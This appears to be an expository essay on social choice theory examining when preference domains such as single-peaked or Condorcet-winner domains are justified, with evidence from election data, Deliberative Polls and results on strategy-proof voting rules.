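Suppose a town adopts the median rule because it is strategy-proof on the single-peaked domain. The domain can safely include orderings that no resident has, since a strategy-proof rule remains strategy-proof on a smaller product domain. But a resident whose ordering lies outside the domain may have a reason to lie. The town therefore has to argue that the domain contains every ordering its residents might have.

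Someone who cites a dictatorial domain to show that the town cannot find a good rule has to argue the reverse, that the residents' possible orderings include enough of the domain for the proof to work. For example, with ten alternatives, a minimal circular domain has 20 orderings, and if the residents could have only 19 of them, a non-dictatorial rule would exist. Extra orderings do not matter, because adding orderings to a minimally rich dictatorial domain leaves it dictatorial.

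This is easy to overlook with Zhou's theorem on public goods, which covers the domain of all continuous and convex preferences. The theorem might not apply even if every resident's preferences are convex, because Border and Jordan's separable quadratic preferences are also convex, and with those the town has a strategy-proof rule, which is to take the median on each issue.

A characterization of strategy-proof rules must justify both the preferences its domain excludes and those it includes. Moulin's median rules are strategy-proof if all preferences are single-peaked. The claim that no other tops-only rules are strategy-proof also requires that every single-peaked ordering be possible. That claim fails if voters always prefer the closer of two alternatives, because some tops-only rules that never choose points in certain parts of the line are then also strategy-proof.

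Barberà and colleagues describe the same two searches in work on Arrow's problem, one for the smallest domains that force dictatorship and one for the largest that avoid it. They consider a complete map of the boundary between these two kinds of domain "more a guide than a feasible objective".

### Restrictions that come from the alternatives

Suppose the town divides a fixed budget between parks and roads, so that the possible divisions form a line. If a resident always prefers a mixture of two divisions to the worse of the two, their preferences are single-peaked. Any division between their favorite, the peak, and another division *z* is a mixture of the two, so they prefer it to *z*. This argument does not require residents to agree on anything or to have thought about the line.

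It does require convexity, which does not always hold. If the roads budget is for a bridge and half the money would leave it unfinished, a resident may prefer both full funding and no funding to half funding. The fairly rich family in the earlier example ranked the medium tax rate last because at that rate it would pay for both private and public schooling. Preferences over tax rates are therefore not necessarily single-peaked, even though the rates have an obvious order.

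A similar argument applies to siting a facility along a road. If people care only about distance, those who want the facility nearby have single-peaked preferences, and those who want it far away have single-dipped ones. Where people live does not determine which they want, and the rules in *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* work only if the town knows each person's type of preference in advance. That assumption may be reasonable for a school, if the town knows which households have children, but it is harder to defend for a shopping mall.

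A restriction can also be well founded without preventing Arrow's impossibility or majority cycles. For example, Arrow's theorem still holds on most domains of selfish preferences over private goods. Political scientists often describe candidates by their positions on several issues and assume that voters prefer candidates closer to their own ideal. Barberà and colleagues report that majority cycles are pervasive in such models without very restrictive additional assumptions.

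### Arrow's appeal to similarity

Arrow treated the unrestricted domain as open to question. After proving the impossibility theorem in *Social Choice and Individual Values*, he spent two chapters on what it means to require that a method work for a wide range of preferences. The first is about selfish people dividing goods. The second, in Barberà and colleagues' account, treats "similarity as the basis of social welfare judgments" and covers two quite different cases.

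One domain restriction assumes that preferences are single-peaked, so people agree on how the alternatives are positioned but disagree about which is best. Another, which Arrow called the idealist position, assumes that everyone has the same preferences over social alternatives. Arrow connected this view with Rousseau's general will and Kant's moral imperative. In the second edition of his book, he added Condorcet's theory of juries, whose members want the same verdict but have different information. If everyone has the same ordering, any unanimous rule gives all voters their favourite and nobody has a reason to lie, but there is little conflict for a voting rule to settle.

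Similarity of the first kind needs an explanation, because people do not automatically think along the same line. The philosopher Christian List calls agreement on the line "meta-agreement". List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, describe how it could arise:

1. People settle on a common issue, such as the trade-off between cost and the environment in energy policy.
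2. They place the alternatives in the same order on it. Coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still.
3. Each person picks a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction.

The third step does not follow from the first two. Suppose gas costs nearly as much as wind and is nearly as dirty as coal. Everyone can then agree that gas lies between coal and wind, but someone who cares equally about cost and cleanliness may rank gas last, which violates single-peakedness. A similar outlook therefore gives people a common ordering of the options, but single-peaked preferences also require something like convexity.

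Preferences can also become single-peaked without any such reasoning. List and colleagues point out that people may copy the rankings of politicians they identify with, which would make the public's preferences nearly single-peaked if the politicians' are.

### How often real preferences are single-peaked

According to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, PrefLib, a large public archive of preference data, contains no single-peaked profile of strict orderings. The test is strict, because one unusual ballot among thousands is enough to fail it. Random ballots rarely pass either. If ten voters choose orderings of three alternatives at random, the chance that all ten are single-peaked on some common line is about 5%. With four alternatives, it is at most about 0.02%. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) therefore concludes that if even a very small real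 data set is single-peaked, chance is unlikely to be the reason.

A more forgiving approach measures how far a profile is from single-peaked, for instance by the number of voters or candidates one would have to remove. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) gives reasons to remove candidates. A new party may be too little known for voters to place it, and a candidate who campaigns on a different topic from everyone else may have no correct place on the line. (Removing all but two candidates always works, so the measure means something only when the number removed is small.)

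*Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations* applies such measures to two sets of election data. Preferences were far from single-peaked in one dimension but came close in two. In two Irish data sets, two dimensions accounted for 65.7% and 47.3% of voters' preferences.

A good fit in two dimensions can be weak evidence that preferences are restricted, because every profile fits when there are few alternatives. Under one definition in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, every profile with up to four alternatives is single-peaked in two dimensions, and every profile with up to 16 is single-peaked in three. Two-dimensional single-peakedness also does not prevent majority cycles. It does not guarantee a strategy-proof rule for elections either, because combining the median positions on each dimension may give a position that no candidate holds.

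### How often a Condorcet winner exists

The evidence for Condorcet winners is much stronger. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for them in four collections of ranked ballots:

| Collection | Elections | With a Condorcet winner | Mean number of candidates | Mean number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public offices | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | 7 | 5,125 |
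| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 328 (100%) | 6 | 48,475 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) | 9 | 33 |

(The means for the online polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner.)

Chance does not explain the results for public elections, because if a large number of voters ranked five candidates at random, there would be a Condorcet winner only about three-quarters of the time. The lower figure for online polls may be partly due to ties, which are common with so few ballots and can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner even if there is no cycle.

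Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, also found a Condorcet winner in most of their data, which come from 7,582 elections. These are elections in a broad sense, and many of the "voters" are not people. In one data set, each ballot is a week's ranking of tennis players.

Brandt and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this kind to justify studying the Condorcet-winner domain. The evidence supports the domain better than it supports the assumption of honest voting, because the ballots may already be strategic and many of these elections used a rule other than majority rule. In a 2022 special election for Congress, Alaska used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner but was eliminated first, and Mary Peltola then beat Sarah Palin. If enough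 Palin supporters who preferred Begich to Peltola had ranked Begich first, Begich would have won. The profile was in the Condorcet-winner domain, but on that domain only majority rule is protected from such manipulation.

Some profiles are also so close to the edge of the domain that a small group of voters can move them into or out of it. In a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis, with roughly 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had ranked them the other way round, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner.

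Turnout can do the same. If three voters have the ordering *abc*, one has *bca* and one has *cab*, then *a* is the Condorcet winner. If two of the *abc* voters stay home, the other three form a cycle. By contrast, a single-peaked profile stays single-peaked if any voter or alternative is removed. Single-peakedness gives a reason to expect a Condorcet winner at the next election too, while a high frequency of Condorcet winners in the past only makes one likely.

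### Whether deliberation brings preferences closer to single-peaked

List and colleagues tested whether discussion leads people to arrange the alternatives along the same line. They used data from nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing materials, spends a weekend in small-group discussions and question sessions with experts, and then answers the same questions again. The data cover 13 issues, each with 132 to 343 participants and three to five alternatives to rank.

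The researchers measured proximity to single-peakedness by the largest share of participants whose preferences are single-peaked on the same line. Six of the issues show the range of results:

| Issue | Participants | Alternatives | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing property-tax revenue, New Haven | 132 | 4 | 0.515 | 0.803 |
| Electricity policy, Texas (one of six polls) | 232 | 4 | 0.405 | 0.556 |
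| Goals for electricity supply, Texas (one of three polls) | 230 | 5 | 0.243 | 0.330 |
| Airport service, New Haven | 132 | 3 | 0.773 | 0.811 |
| Head of state, Australia | 343 | 3 | 0.828 | 0.776 |
| Future of the monarchy, Britain | 258 | 3 | 0.651 | 0.647 |

The average increase over all 13 issues was 0.101. It was 0.141 for the seven issues that had received little public attention and 0.116 for the three with moderate attention. The three prominent issues, which people had presumably discussed already, showed an average decrease of 0.006.

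On average, participants' first choices became slightly more divided, so they did not simply come to want the same thing. Learning seems to have mattered. On the ten issues with enough factual questions, proximity rose by an average of 0.147 among the participants who knew more at the end and 0.052 among the others. An experiment within the New Haven poll suggests that the discussions themselves also mattered. Half the participants discussed revenue sharing first and half second, and in each group most or all of the increase in proximity on that issue came during the period that included that discussion.

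The 13 results are not independent, since several polls asked the same people about two issues. The scores also have a minimum that depends on the number of alternatives. With three alternatives, every strict ordering is single-peaked on two of the three possible lines, so the best line must fit at least two-thirds of voters with strict orderings. The British scores are below two-thirds only because some participants were indifferent between alternatives, so these scores are not evidence of shared structure.

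Even the largest increase left a fifth of the participants outside the domain. Cycles may still be unlikely at that level. Higher proximity made a Condorcet winner more likely in List and colleagues' simulations, and all 13 issues had one before and after deliberation. But strategy-proofness must hold for every voter, so a score of 0.8 does not guarantee it.

### Restrictions that make a theorem work

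Campbell and Kelly acknowledge in their 2003 paper that "we are loading the dice" by choosing the Condorcet-winner domain, a large domain on which majority rule always has a winner. They add that their proof would also work on much smaller domains, but that they preferred an uncomplicated one to keep the proof transparent. These are good reasons for a mathematician to study the domain, but they are not evidence that the voters in a particular election will produce a profile that belongs to it.

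The same is true of Fishburn's alternating scheme, which allows many orderings without cycles but corresponds to no known pattern of opinion. Puppe proved that only single-peaked domains combine three attractive properties. This may help explain why economists assume single-peakedness so often, but voters' preferences need not have those properties.

Results showing that a good rule requires a restricted domain are easy to misread as reasons to assume the restriction holds. Under the conditions of Chatterji, Sanver and Sen, a good strategy-proof rule exists only if preferences are semi-single-peaked. A town that wants such a rule can check whether its residents' preferences meet this condition, but wanting the rule is not evidence that they do.

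### A few voters outside the domain

Even one household can break the guarantee. Suppose the fairly rich family and two other households set the tax rate by the median rule, and one of the others has its peak at the medium rate and the other at the high rate. If the family names its true peak, the result is the medium rate, which is its last choice. It can get the high rate instead by naming that as its peak.

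However, the family's presence gives residents with single-peaked preferences no reason to lie, because they do best by naming their true peak whatever ballots the others submit. In a large town, the family will seldom be able to change the median.

Majority rule is less robust in one respect, because a single voter whose preferences are not single-peaked can leave it without a winner. The orderings *abc* and *bca* are both single-peaked on the line *a*, *b*, *c*, but *cab* is not. If three voters have these orderings, majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. This cycle leaves the rule with no winner to select, which affects all three voters.

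### Unknown lines and unexpected ballots

The town can use the median rule only if it knows the order of the alternatives before people vote. This is easy for tax rates but may not be for candidates or constitutional reforms. In eight of List and colleagues' 13 cases, the order that fitted the most participants changed over the weekend of deliberation. The best order for the Australian participants at first put a directly elected president between the Queen and a president appointed by parliament, but after deliberation it put the appointed president in the middle.

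Penn, Patty and Gailmard (2011) prove in *Manipulation and Single-Peakedness* that finding the line from the ballots does not solve the problem. When preferences are single-peaked on some line but the rule does not use an order fixed in advance, any rule that no coalition can manipulate is dictatorial. They conclude that most real lawmaking systems give people an incentive to misrepresent their preferences, even when there is only one policy dimension.

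List and colleagues reply that this does not contradict Moulin's theorem, because the manipulations involve leaving the single-peaked domain. In the earlier example of a lie that creates a cycle, for instance, the honest orderings *acb*, *bca* and *cab* are all single-peaked on the line *a*, *c*, *b*, but no line fits the ballots once voter 1 reports *abc*. Blin and Satterthwaite's 1976 result on unrestricted ballots concerns the same problem.

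If the town knows the line, it can prevent such lies by asking each voter only for a peak. Voter 1 can then name *a*, *b* or *c*, each of which is the peak of some single-peaked ordering, so no ballot falls outside the domain. The median of the honest peaks is *c*, and voter 1 cannot change it to *a*. The designer often loses nothing by asking only for peaks. Weymark (2004) notes in *Strategy-Proofness and the Tops-Only Property* that on many domains, strategy-proof rules with a suitably regular range cannot use any other information.

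This is only a partial answer, because it does not help if the town has the wrong line and does not stop the fairly rich family from naming a false peak. It is also unavailable for majority rule on the whole Condorcet-winner domain, where the Condorcet winner may be nobody's peak. Cycles there need another method, such as Dasgupta and Maskin's lottery, which relies on coalition members being unwilling to take risks.

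### Not knowing which reports are admissible

Campbell and Kelly reply that single-peakedness shares this drawback of the Condorcet-winner domain, partly because voters need to know the line. They also point out that single-peakedness can be a condition on whole profiles, and that the set of all profiles that are single-peaked on some line is not a product domain either.

The strength of this reply depends on the justification for single-peakedness. If the justification is evidence that some line usually fits the ballots, the two domains do share the defect, and Penn and colleagues' theorem shows how serious it is. If the justification is the nature of the alternatives, as with a budget, the line is public before anyone votes, so an election official could print a list of all the admissible orderings and voters could check their own ballots against it. Such a list would not help on the Condorcet-winner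 domain with three or more voters, because any ordering is admissible for a voter when all the others share a favourite.
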